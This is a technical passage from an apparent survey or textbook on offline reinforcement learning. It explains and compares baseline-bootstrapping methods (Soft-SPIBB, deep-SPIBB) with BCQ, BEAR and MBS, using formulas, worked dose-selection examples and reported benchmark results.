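In the version for neural networks, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{\tilde N(s,a)}$, where $\tilde N$ is the pseudo-count. If two actions each have a pseudo-count of $n$, moving a probability of $m$ from one to the other uses $2m/\sqrt n$ of the budget. With a budget of 0.2, the policy can move a probability of up to 0.1 if both pseudo-counts are 1, 0.2 if they are 4, 0.5 if they are 25, and 1 if they are 100. An action with a pseudo-count of zero has infinite uncertainty, so it keeps its baseline probability.

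The budget limits how wrong the predicted gain in a state can be. That gain is the sum, over actions, of each action's Q-value times the change in that action's probability. If every Q-value is off by at most $c \cdot u(s,a)$ for some constant $c$, the gain is off by at most $c\,\varepsilon$. The form $1/\sqrt n$ suits $u(s,a)$ because the typical error of an average of $n$ random outcomes shrinks at that rate. Extending the argument from one state to a sequence of decisions is harder, and Scholl and colleagues showed that the published safety proof for Soft-SPIBB relies on an assumption that does not hold in general.

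The hard rule is the special case where the uncertainty is infinite for pairs in the bootstrapped set and $\varepsilon/2$ for all others. Any change to the probability of a pair in the set would exceed the limit $\varepsilon$, so those probabilities stay fixed. Changes to the other probabilities add up to at most 2, since a policy can move at most a total probability of 1 between actions. Weighted by their uncertainty, these changes total at most $2 \times \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$, so the policy may make them freely.

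With the uncertainty set to $1/\sqrt{\tilde N}$, the soft rule allows small changes to actions that the hard rule would freeze, but it also limits large changes to actions that the hard rule would leave free. In the worked example of SPIBB-DQN, the hard rule moved a probability of 0.5 from a dose with 40 similar patients to one with 12. Under the soft rule, this change would use $0.5 \times (0.158 + 0.289) = 0.223$, which exceeds a budget of 0.2.

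Several popular online methods, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO), also keep a new policy close to an old one. Nadjahi and colleagues explain that these methods would not serve the same purpose offline. If each update only has to stay close to the previous policy, small changes add up, and the policy ends up where Basic RL would have taken it. If every update has to stay close to the baseline regardless of the data, the method is too conservative. Soft-SPIBB always measures change from the baseline but allows more change where the log has more data.

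### Moving probability step by step

In each state, the best policy within the budget is the solution of a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one for every state in every round of training is slow, so Soft-SPIBB-DQN uses an approximate procedure:

1. Start from the baseline's probabilities with the full budget, $E = \varepsilon$.
2. Take the action $a^-$ with the lowest Q-value.
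3. Find the action $a^+$ with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty, $\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^-)\big)/u(s,a)$.
4. Move probability from $a^-$ to $a^+$. The amount $m$ is the smallest of three numbers: the probability that $a^-$ still has, $E/(2u(s,a^-))$ and $E/(2u(s,a^+))$.
5. Subtract the cost, $m\,\big(u(s,a^-) + u(s,a^+)\big)$, from $E$. Go on to the action with the next-lowest Q-value, and stop when the best action is reached or the budget is gone.

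The 2s in step 4 reserve half of the remaining budget for each of the two actions, so a move cannot exceed the budget. After the last step, the algorithm keeps the new probabilities only if their expected value under the current Q-values is at least that of the previous round's policy. Without this check, the approximate procedure could alternate between two policies forever.

The earlier example had four doses with baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, Q-values of 1, 2, 5 and −1, and pseudo-counts of 40, 12, 3 and 1. These pseudo-counts give uncertainties of 0.158, 0.289, 0.577 and 1. The budget here is 0.2.

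The algorithm takes probability from dose 4 first because it has the lowest value. The gain per unit of uncertainty is $2/0.158 = 12.6$ for dose 1 and 10.4 for both dose 2 and dose 3, so all of dose 4's probability moves to dose 1. This uses $0.1 \times (1 + 0.158) = 0.116$ of the uncertainty allowance and leaves 0.084. The algorithm then takes probability from dose 1, which now has 0.6. Dose 3 has the highest gain per unit of uncertainty, but its high uncertainty limits the move to $0.084/(2 \times 0.577) = 0.073$. This uses 0.054 of the allowance and leaves 0.031. Finally, the algorithm moves 0.026 from dose 2 to dose 3. The final probabilities for doses 1 to 4 are about (0.53, 0.27, 0.20, 0).

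The published code, *spibb.py*, differs slightly from the paper's pseudo-code. If an action still has probability that can be moved after a transfer, the code tries to move it to the next-best action before taking probability from another action. Calculated by hand, the result for the same example is about (0.47, 0.35, 0.18, 0). Comparing results therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

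The procedure is far from optimal here. It begins with dose 4, which has the lowest value but is also the most uncertain, so removing it uses more than half the budget. It would be best to leave dose 4 alone and move a probability of 0.27 from dose 1 to dose 3. The table compares the policies, first with the estimated Q-values and then supposing that dose 3 is really worth 0 instead of 5.

| Policy | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Estimated value | Value if dose 3 is worth 0 |
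|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Hard rule, threshold 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Soft rule, approximate | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| Soft rule, exact | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 2.59 | 0.73 |

The exact solution would give 37% of these patients a dose that only about three similar patients have received. If that dose's high estimated value was due to luck, the new policy is worse than the baseline. The approximate procedure doubles the dose's probability, while the hard rule leaves it unchanged. A budget therefore allows some risk on poorly tested actions if their estimated value is high enough. A hospital that would never accept this risk should keep the threshold.

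### Results for the soft version

Nadjahi and colleagues first compared the methods on randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, using more than 100,000 runs. With a strong baseline, Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest averages but were unsafe in their worst runs. The approximate soft rule beat the hard rule both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Solving the linear program exactly gave slightly better averages and slightly worse safety, as in the example, and the researchers judged that this did not justify the extra computation.

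For the helicopter task, they replaced the training target of SPIBB-DQN with

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the approximate procedure gives in the next state. In the four-dose example this target is $0.9 \times 2.07 = 1.86$, close to the hard rule's 1.8. It rises gradually from 1.35 to 4.5 as the budget grows, whereas the hard rule's target jumps from one value to another as the threshold changes.

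The two versions used the same pseudo-counts, and each ran with its best setting for every dataset size. The table gives the mean score followed by the 10%-CVaR. The baseline had a mean score of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59.

| Transitions | Hard threshold | Soft budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 / 1.91 | 2.72 / 1.88 |
| 3,000 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.23 / 2.38 |
| 6,000 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.54 |
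| 10,000 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.61 / 2.69 |

With 1,000 or 3,000 transitions, the soft and hard versions perform similarly. With 10,000, the soft version's average gain over the baseline is 1.31, about a fifth more than the hard version's 1.09, and its worst runs are also better. The worst tenth of each version's runs average more than the baseline's mean with 3,000 or more transitions, but neither version achieves this with 1,000.

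Performance also depended less on the budget than on the threshold, and the best budget varied less with dataset size. Someone who cannot try many settings in a simulator may value this more than the higher score. However, Nadjahi and colleagues report that the soft version took about 50% longer to run.

Scholl and colleagues later proposed charging only for increases in probability:

$$\sum_{a} u(s,a)\,\max\big(0,\ \pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

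This lets the agent drop an uncertain action freely, as in the looser tabular variant $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB. In the example, the agent could stop using dose 4 without drawing on its budget and use the whole budget for a better dose. Each transfer of probability now counts against the budget once instead of twice, and the best budgets in the experiments were half those of the original soft version. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy in the example is (0.43, 0.30, 0.27, 0).

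This variant performed best of the SPIBB family on two tabular benchmarks, though it has no safety proof. Like $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, it probably works because a sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions. Neither benchmark used a neural network, so it is not yet known whether the advantage carries over to pseudo-counts or learned scores.

### Deep-SPIBB

Soft-SPIBB-DQN still needed the baseline's exact probabilities and a distance between states. Deep-SPIBB, which *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2022, learns replacements for both. It has three parts:

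- The behaviour policy $\hat\beta(a \mid s)$ is a classifier that predicts the logged action from the state. It takes the place of the baseline.
- The uncertainty score $\hat u(s,a)$ combines the error of networks trained to match random priors with the action's probability under $\hat\beta$.
- The Q-network estimates the value of each action. The researchers used QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average.

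The classifier and the uncertainty score are built before the Q-network is trained. During training, the approximate procedure computes a policy in each logged next state, starting from $\hat\beta$ with a budget $\varepsilon_{train}$. The training target is the average Q-value under that policy, as in Soft-SPIBB-DQN. After training, the agent chooses actions by running the same procedure in each new state, with the final Q-values and a budget $\varepsilon_{eval}$. The finished policy requires only its networks, so the hospital would no longer have to keep patient records to look up similar cases.

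The standard version uses the same budget for training and acting, while generalised deep-SPIBB lets them differ. Its extreme settings correspond to familiar methods:

| Training budget | Acting budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| any | zero | imitation of the logged behaviour |
| zero | unlimited | one-step improvement |
| unlimited | unlimited | greedy learning, as in offline DQN |

With an acting budget of zero, the agent follows the classifier and ignores the Q-values. With a training budget of zero, the Q-network learns how well each action turns out if the doctors make every later decision as they did in the log. An agent that then picks the highest-valued action performs one-step improvement, meaning it improves the old policy once without accounting for how further improvements would change the values. With both budgets unlimited, nothing stops the agent from choosing overestimated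 actions.

It makes sense to set a stricter budget for training than for acting. An error in the training target spreads to the preceding state and from there to earlier ones, while an error made when acting leads to a poor choice but does not change the Q-values. In the four-dose example, the doubtful value of dose 3 contributes 0.45 to the target with a training budget of zero, about 0.90 with a budget of 0.2, and 4.5 with no limit.

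Tests on the Atari games Seaquest and Pong support this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried many combinations of training and acting budgets, and a low training budget with a higher acting budget generally worked best. The best acting budget stayed about the same whatever the training budget, so an engineer need not test every combination. Trying another acting budget also takes little compute, because the Q-network does not depend on it.

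However, a training budget of zero can miss improvements that depend on more than one change to the policy. Suppose a low first dose works well only if a higher dose follows, and doctors rarely gave the two in that order. Values learned from their behaviour would underrate the low dose, and one round of improvement would not correct this. In the tabular experiments of Nadjahi and colleagues, stopping after one round did not make the policies safer, and it limited their performance when the dataset was large. A small positive training budget therefore seems preferable to zero when the log is large enough to support several changes in sequence.

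### Constraining the policy or penalising values

Deep-SPIBB could have used the same uncertainty score as a value penalty, by subtracting $\alpha\,\hat u(s,a)$ from each reward and then learning greedily. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this pessimism and argue against it because of what happens when the score is wrong.

Suppose the baseline always gives dose A, which has a value of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Dose B has an estimated value of 5 from two lucky cases, and the network wrongly gives it an uncertainty of only 0.1. After the penalty, A is worth $1 - 0.2\alpha$ and B is worth $5 - 0.1\alpha$. The agent picks B however strong the penalty is, because a stronger penalty increases B's lead. With a policy constraint, moving a probability of $m$ from A to B uses $0.3m$ of the uncertainty budget. A budget of 0.03 therefore allows at most one patient in ten to receive dose B. This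 falls to one in a hundred with a budget of 0.003 and to none with a budget of zero. A tighter budget limits the damage even though B's uncertainty estimate is wrong.

The same thing happens over a sequence of decisions. As $\alpha$ grows, the real rewards matter less, and the agent learns to reach whatever states and actions have the lowest scores, including any whose scores are too low by mistake. With a small $\alpha$, the agent is greedy and seeks out overestimated rewards instead, and there may be no safe value in between.

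DUIPI, an older tabular method, had a related problem. It penalizes each Q-value by subtracting a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, but Scholl and colleagues found that it could still choose actions that never occurred in the data. Performance improved greatly when they added a policy constraint that gives such actions a probability of zero wherever possible.

However, the argument shows only that a safe budget exists. Someone still has to choose it, and a budget of zero gives no improvement. A wrong score is also dangerous when the budget is large. With a budget of 0.3, the constrained agent in the example could give dose B to everyone.

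Deep-SPIBB also does not fall back on the true baseline, because $\hat\beta$ is a learned network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they expect the classifier to be more reliable than the uncertainty score, because predicting an action from a state is easier than judging how common every combination of state and action is. That is plausible when there are few actions, but a learned imitation can still perform worse than the baseline. On the helicopter task, the classifier that stood in for the baseline did clearly worse than the baseline, and an agent with a budget of zero would have had the same drop in performance.

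In deep-SPIBB, one classifier error can also cause harm in two ways. If $\hat\beta$ assigns 5% probability to a dose that doctors never used for a certain kind of patient, the fallback policy will give that dose to one such patient in twenty. The same error makes the dose look better tested, which allows the agent to raise its probability further. A hospital with a written protocol should use the protocol's probabilities as the fallback and use the classifier only for the score.

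### Tests with good and poor uncertainty estimates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared deep-SPIBB with four other methods. Two were plain imitation of the logged behaviour and the value penalty, which used the same uncertainty scores as deep-SPIBB. The other two, BCQ and conservative Q-learning (CQL), do not use uncertainty scores. BCQ allows only actions that are likely enough under the learned behaviour policy, and CQL lowers the values of actions in general while raising those of the logged ones.

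The first tests used two small tasks. Cartpole has a short list of measurements as its state, and its datasets held 20,000 transitions. Catch is a ten-step game with an image as its state, and its datasets held only 2,000. For each task, the researchers created five types of dataset:

- data from one moderately trained policy
- data from five such policies mixed together
- data from a policy that acts at random
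- an equal mixture of random and moderately trained behaviour
- an equal mixture of random and expert behaviour

The experiments used ten types of dataset, each generated with ten random seeds, for 100 datasets in all. Generalised deep-SPIBB scored higher than the value penalty on all ten types, and the standard version did so on nine. The generalised version also scored highest of all the methods on every type except Catch with five mixed policies, where BCQ and CQL did slightly better.

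Deep-SPIBB did better than the value penalty on the harder tasks. On Cartpole, where uncertainty is easier to estimate, both methods did much better than BCQ and CQL. On Catch, the value penalty did badly, while deep-SPIBB roughly matched BCQ and CQL. Atari was harder still, with complex images and only 1% of the trajectories in a standard collection. There the value penalty never scored as high as plain imitation, while deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as high.

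We would expect this if the penalty leads the policy to exploit mistakes in the uncertainty score. But this is not a clean test, because the tasks differ in more than the quality of their scores. For example, Catch also has a tenth of Cartpole's data. Corrupting the scores on a single task and measuring how much each method declines would give more direct evidence.

The value penalty may also have performed worse than it could have. The researchers tried strengths of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on Atari. RaMDP worked well only in a narrow range on the grid task, so such a coarse search could easily have missed a good setting. Like the network version of RaMDP, their formula also never directly penalises an action missing from the log. The methods that combine random networks with soft actor-critic penalise the actions their own policy proposes, and they performed well on the D4RL tasks. The results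 therefore favour the constraint only over this particular penalty.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that earlier work found RaMDP as good as Soft-SPIBB when the uncertainty estimates were reliable and the penalty was carefully tuned. The helicopter results only partly support this. With 10,000 transitions, sensible pseudo-counts and its best setting, RaMDP's average was not far below Soft-SPIBB's, but its worst runs were much worse.

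The deep-SPIBB experiments can't show whether the method is safe, because they report averages and their spread but not the worst runs. Ten seeds per type of dataset, and three on Atari, are too few to estimate rare failures. The reported scores also come from the best of four settings for each method, chosen by running the policies in the real environment, so they show what deep-SPIBB can achieve once someone has found a good budget.

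### Where deep-SPIBB falls short

On Atari, deep-SPIBB was only slightly better than BCQ and about level with CQL, which needs no uncertainty score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that it does not surpass CQL in hard environments, and they attribute this to poor uncertainty estimates. The comparison of uncertainty scores on Seaquest fits that explanation, since most of the benefit there seemed to come from the part based on action probability, which BCQ also uses. Better estimates of how familiar a state is might give deep-SPIBB an advantage, as they seem to have done on Cartpole.

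Like SPIBB-DQN, deep-SPIBB works only with a finite list of actions, because its procedure has to rank them all and move probability between them. For continuous actions, an integral could replace the sum in the constraint, but there would still be no finite list of actions to rank. The soft actor-critic methods from the earlier sections handle continuous actions, but those that use counts or random networks put the uncertainty into a value penalty, and ReBRAC stays close to the logged actions without measuring uncertainty.

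Another weakness is that every state has its own budget. A policy that stays within the limit in each state can still depart a little from the baseline at all 50 decisions in a patient's treatment, and the patient may end up in a condition that the log hardly covers. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) instead limits the number of decisions at which the policy may choose an action outside the data, because extrapolation errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task and some decisions matter much more than others. A hospital could use such a limit to allow a new dose at the few points where it is expected to help most and follow the existing protocol the rest of the time.

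## Choosing between baseline bootstrapping, BCQ and BEAR

SPIBB lets the new policy change an action's probability only if there is enough data on that action. BCQ and BEAR, two better-known methods from the same period, instead use a support constraint, which restricts actions according to how likely the data-collecting policy was to take them in a given state. Both methods learn these probabilities from the log, so they need neither counts nor a written protocol. They are easier to set up than SPIBB-DQN, but they may allow a dose that only two patients received and reject one that a thousand received.

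### BCQ: choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, designed batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) for continuous actions, such as infusion rates. It trains a generative model $G$, a network that produces actions like those the log shows in a given state. To act, BCQ draws $n$ actions from $G$, lets another network $\xi$ adjust each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest Q-value:

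$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_1, \dots, a_n \sim G(s), \quad |\xi| \le \Phi.$$

With one sample and no adjustment, this is imitation. With many samples and large adjustments, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. The training target combines two Q-networks, with weight $\lambda$ on the lower value, so that disagreement between them makes an action less attractive:

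$$y = r + \gamma \max_i \Big[ \lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda) \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) \Big],$$

where the $a_i$ are the adjusted actions in the next state.

For a short list of actions, a classifier can give every probability directly. The discrete version, from Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, therefore drops the sampling and the adjustment. It keeps every action whose probability is more than a fraction $\tau$ of the most likely action's:

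$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,:\; G(a \mid s)\,/\,\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s) \;>\; \tau} Q(s,a).$$

If $\tau = 0.3$ and the most common dose has a probability of 0.5, BCQ considers only doses with a probability above 0.15. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the training target. At $\tau = 0$, BCQ is plain Q-learning, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, it comes closer to always choosing the most common dose.

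The 2019 paper that introduced BCQ proves that BCQL, a tabular version restricted to state-action pairs in the log, converges to the best policy that uses only those pairs. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The theorem requires the log to contain what happened after every recorded next state, unless the episode ended there. It also requires a deterministic environment, where one transition is enough to know what an action does in a given state. This rules out settings such as hospitals, where the same dose can help one patient and not another.

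In simulated robot tasks, BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy every time. In one experiment, two copies of the same conventional algorithm learned from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that went into it, and the other did much worse in every trial.

### BEAR: staying within the data's support

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, considered BCQ too close to imitation. In their method, BEAR, a policy network (the actor) proposes actions itself. The actor maximises the lowest value given by an ensemble of $K$ Q-networks, subject to a limit on its distance from the logged actions:

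$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal D}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)} \Big[ \min_{j=1,\dots,K} Q_j(s,a) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal D} \big[ \mathrm{MMD}(\mathcal D(s), \pi(\cdot \mid s)) \big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples using a similarity score $k$ between actions. Let $\bar k_{\mathcal D \mathcal D}$ be the average of $k$ over all pairs of sampled logged actions, $\bar k_{\pi\pi}$ the average over all pairs of the actor's samples, and $\bar k_{\mathcal D \pi}$ the average over pairs with one action from each. Then

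$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar k_{\mathcal D \mathcal D} + \bar k_{\pi\pi} - 2\, \bar k_{\mathcal D \pi}.$$

Kumar and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05.

BEAR aims to restrict which actions the policy may take, but not how often it takes them. MMD does this only approximately. The exact MMD is zero only when the policy's action distribution is identical to the doctors', so it also penalises a policy for favouring an action that doctors used less often. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that, with few samples, MMD behaves more like a comparison with a uniform distribution over the supported actions, and four or five samples worked better than ten. The limit also applies to the average over logged states, so the actor can go well outside the data in a few states if it stays close elsewhere.

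Their theory concerns value iteration restricted to a set of policies $\Pi$. It bounds the final loss compared with the optimal policy by

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \Big[ C(\Pi)\, \mathbb{E}_\mu \big[ \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi\, \delta(s,a) \big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \alpha(\Pi) \Big].$$

Here $\delta$ bounds the fitting error in each round and $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. The coefficient $C(\Pi)$ measures how far policies in the set can deviate from the data, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures the loss from leaving better policies out. Enlarging the set raises $C$ and lowers $\alpha$.

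For the set of policies that avoid every action with a probability below $\epsilon$, a second theorem gives

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon) \le C(\beta) \Big( 1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\, f(\epsilon)} \Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the data-collecting policy and $f(\epsilon)$ is the data frequency of the rarest state that these policies can reach. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the factor in brackets is about 87 if that state makes up 10% of the data, and about 85,500 if it makes up 0.01%. The theorem therefore gives little protection when a policy restricted to likely actions can still reach rare states.

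In tests with a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR clearly beat BCQ, whose scores often stayed near those of imitation. BEAR also did well on random data, where BCQ did poorly, and both did well on expert data. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

Kumar and colleagues argue that if the data policy is nearly uniform, BCQ will force the new policy to act almost randomly. This does not apply to discrete BCQ, which allows all 25 doses if they are equally common, because every ratio is then 1.

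### Two states where the rules disagree

Suppose state A occurs 4 times in the log, and doctors gave each of two doses twice. State B occurs 100,000 times, and doctors gave the usual dose 99,000 times and another dose 1,000 times.

| State and dose | Times given | Share in that state | BCQ, $\tau = 0.3$ | SPIBB, threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, either dose | 2 | 50% | free to choose | baseline probability |
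| B, usual dose | 99,000 | 99% | free to choose | free to choose |
| B, rare dose | 1,000 | 1% | barred | free to choose |

BCQ lets the policy choose between the doses in A, though only two patients received each, and excludes a dose in B that a thousand patients received. SPIBB doesn't let the policy choose between the doses in A, but it allows the dose in B. A tabular version of BEAR that excludes actions with a probability below 0.05 would allow and exclude the same doses as BCQ.

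BCQ's mistake in A can do harm even though few patients are ever in that state. If one of the doses happened to produce two good outcomes, the Q-values for A will be high, and the new policy may steer more patients towards it.

The methods also differ in how they treat actions that fail their tests. BCQ excludes them from both the policy and the training target, while SPIBB keeps them at their baseline probabilities. The earlier example had four doses with baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and Q-values of 1, 2, 5 and −1. With $\tau = 0.3$, BCQ excludes the last two doses and gives everyone dose 2. Its target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which happens to equal SPIBB-DQN's, but the doubtful value of dose 3 contributes 0.45 to SPIBB-DQN's target and nothing to BCQ's. With $\tau = 0.1$, BCQ allows all four doses, gives everyone dose 3, and has the same target as DQN, 4.5.

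Excluding an action keeps its unreliable value out of the target, but it can make the new policy worse than the baseline. If the rare dose in state B is better than the usual one, a policy that never gives it does slightly worse there than the doctors did, no matter how large the log is. SPIBB cannot fall below the baseline in this way because its copying rule always allows the baseline policy.

### Learning from rarely visited states

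In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), Liu, Agarwal and colleagues built two small problems to expose such weaknesses. One lasts two steps, and the other, a "combination lock" with two actions, lasts ten. In each, the best policy leads to one particular state. They ran each algorithm 100 times at each dataset size and recorded how often it found the best policy.

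On the combination lock, BCQL and tabular BEAR did badly because they learned from the values of rarely visited states. On the two-step problem, SPIBB failed when it had to estimate the baseline from the log. More data made the results worse at first. If a misleading state accounts for one transition in a thousand, a log of 100 transitions will usually not contain it. A log of 1,000 will contain it about once, and a single lucky outcome can then mislead the algorithm. A log of a million transitions contains enough visits to correct the error.

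SPIBB is robust to rare states when it has the true baseline probabilities. Suppose a state occurs once in the log. The doctor gave a dose that the protocol uses 5% of the time, and the patient did so well that the dose's estimated value is 10. All other doses keep their starting value of 0. If SPIBB uses the protocol's probabilities, it values the state at $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. If it estimates the probabilities from counts, the recorded dose has a probability of 1 and the state's value is 10. BCQ also gets 10, because the recorded dose is the only one it allows.

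An estimated baseline can still work. On the helicopter task, SPIBB-DQN with a baseline inferred by a classifier nearly always outperformed the true baseline when the log was large. A classifier can learn from similar states, while raw counts treat every state separately. But the classifier's estimate is also unreliable for a state that resembles nothing else in the log.

### Filtering by state and action together

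The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to test how common the state and action are together. Let $\hat\mu(s,a)$ be the estimated share of the data that a pair accounts for, or its density if states are continuous. With a threshold $b$, the filter is

$$\zeta(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat\mu(s,a) \ge b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the training target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\, Q(s',a').$$

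The final policy also maximises the filtered values. Liu and colleagues call the method MBS, for "marginalized behavior supported". Its Q-iteration form, MBS-QI, uses this target, while a policy-iteration form, MBS-PI, averages the filtered values over the current policy instead of taking the maximum.

With $n$ transitions, a threshold of $b$ corresponds to a count of $bn$, so the same pairs pass the threshold in MBS as in SPIBB with $N_\wedge = bn$. Unlike SPIBB, MBS gives all other pairs a value of zero. In the example of the state that occurs once, it would give that state a value of 0. Both forms of MBS found the best policy in the two small problems.

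Zero is a cautious value only because the paper assumes that returns are never negative. If a hospital scores a death as −1, an unfamiliar treatment assigned a value of 0 will look better than a familiar one with a high death rate. In that case, the lowest possible return should replace zero.

### What the bound guarantees

Earlier theory for this kind of learning usually assumed concentrability, which means that no possible policy visits any pair much more often than the data do. One terrible policy that nobody would use is enough to break this assumption. Liu and colleagues instead compare their result with the policies that the data cover. A policy $\tilde\pi$ belongs to this group if it spends at most a fraction $\epsilon_\zeta$ of its time, with later steps discounted, on pairs that the filter rejects. The theorem for MBS-PI makes these assumptions:

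- The transitions in the log are independent draws from one distribution $\mu$.
- No policy, at any step, visits a pair with a probability or density above $U$.
- With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total variation distance between the estimated and true data distributions is at most $\epsilon_\mu$.
- The set $F$ of available Q-functions can represent the result of each filtered update, up to an error $\epsilon_F$.
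- The set $\Pi$ of available policies can represent the best filtered choice of actions, up to an error $\epsilon_\Pi$.

Let $C = U/b$, and let $K$ be the number of evaluation rounds for each policy. After at least $K$ policy improvements, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$,

$$v^{\tilde\pi} - v^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; C H^3 \left[ O\!\left( V_{max} \sqrt{\frac{\ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \right) + 6 V_{max}\,\epsilon_\mu + 8\sqrt{\epsilon_F} \right] + H^2 \left[ 3 V_{max}\, \gamma^{K-1} + 2C\epsilon_\Pi \right] + H\, \epsilon_\zeta V_{max},$$

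where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $v^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start. The $O(\cdot)$ term, multiplied by $CH^3$, is the sampling error. The rest of the first bracket covers errors in the density estimate and the Q-functions. The second bracket covers the effect of stopping evaluation after $K$ rounds and errors in the policy class. The last term is the value that $\tilde\pi$ could have gained from pairs the filter rejects. If an optimal policy rarely visits poorly covered pairs, the learned policy is close to optimal even when the data say nothing about most other policies.

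In the proof, every state has an extra action that ends the episode with no further reward. Replacing a rejected action's value with zero is equivalent to taking this extra action. The algorithm therefore correctly evaluates a slightly different process, and a policy that is well covered by the data loses little value in that process because it seldom has to take the extra action.

The bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $U = 1$ and $b = 0.001$, the sampling error falls below $V_{max}$ only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{18}$, even without the constant and the logarithm. The bound also does not support a fixed count threshold. The small problems used $b = 10/n$, which makes $C$ proportional to $n$ and the sampling error proportional to $\sqrt n$, so the bound gets worse with more data. For this error to shrink, the count threshold $bn$ must grow faster than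 $\sqrt n$.

The theorem also compares $\hat\pi$ with covered policies, and the baseline may not be one of them. A separate result guarantees performance close to the baseline's in finite problems, but only if the threshold $b$ is no higher than the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data, so that the filter rejects none of the baseline's actions. A hospital that sets $b$ higher could get a policy worse than its protocol, because MBS drops rare treatments that SPIBB would keep.

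MBS-QI has a similar bound, with $H^2$ in place of $H^3$. The bound also includes a term for how far the comparison policy is from the best choice among well-covered actions, and more data does not necessarily reduce this term.

### Experiments with the filter

Liu and colleagues tested MBS-QI on CartPole, with the state divided into 10,000 cells and a log of 10,000 transitions. The data came from a nearly optimal policy that took a random action between 10% and 90% of the time. All methods estimated their probabilities from counts, and each used the best of two or three thresholds. Only MBS-QI always beat both imitation and plain Q-learning. According to the appendix, however, it tied with SPIBB, the best of the other methods, for most noise levels and thresholds. At its best threshold, MBS-QI did better than SPIBB.

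One experiment added a state filter to BCQ on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with continuous actions. A second generative model scored how familiar each state was, and the target excluded the future value of states below the 2nd percentile. The training data were 100,000 transitions from a noisy, nearly optimal policy. Plain BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued. Filtered BCQ kept its performance, so a small number of unusual states seem to have caused much of the damage. This is evidence for adding a state filter to BCQ, but the experiment used only five random seeds and did not include SPIBB.

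### Missing the optimum with unlimited data

Buckman and colleagues divide cautious offline methods into two families. Uncertainty-aware methods penalise a policy for relying on poorly known outcomes, and this penalty shrinks as data accumulate. Proximal methods penalise it for differing from the data-collecting policy. In each state, their penalty is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big| \pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_{\mathcal D}(a \mid s) \big|,$$

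where $\hat\pi_{\mathcal D}$ is the policy estimated from the log and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The amount of data does not appear in the formula.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 10. If $\alpha = 0.05$, moving all the probability from one dose to another incurs a penalty of 5. If doctors usually give a dose with a value of 4 and occasionally one with a value of 8, moving all the probability to the second would gain only 4. The policy therefore wouldn't change, even with enough patients to estimate both values almost perfectly.

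The researchers show that a proximal penalty is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty that always assumes the largest possible error, so a tighter error estimate can only improve the guarantee. In a grid world with up to 200,000 samples, the uncertainty-aware method approached the optimum, while the proximal one levelled off below it. They tested only proximal methods with neural networks because they believed nobody yet knew how to compute valid uncertainties for networks.

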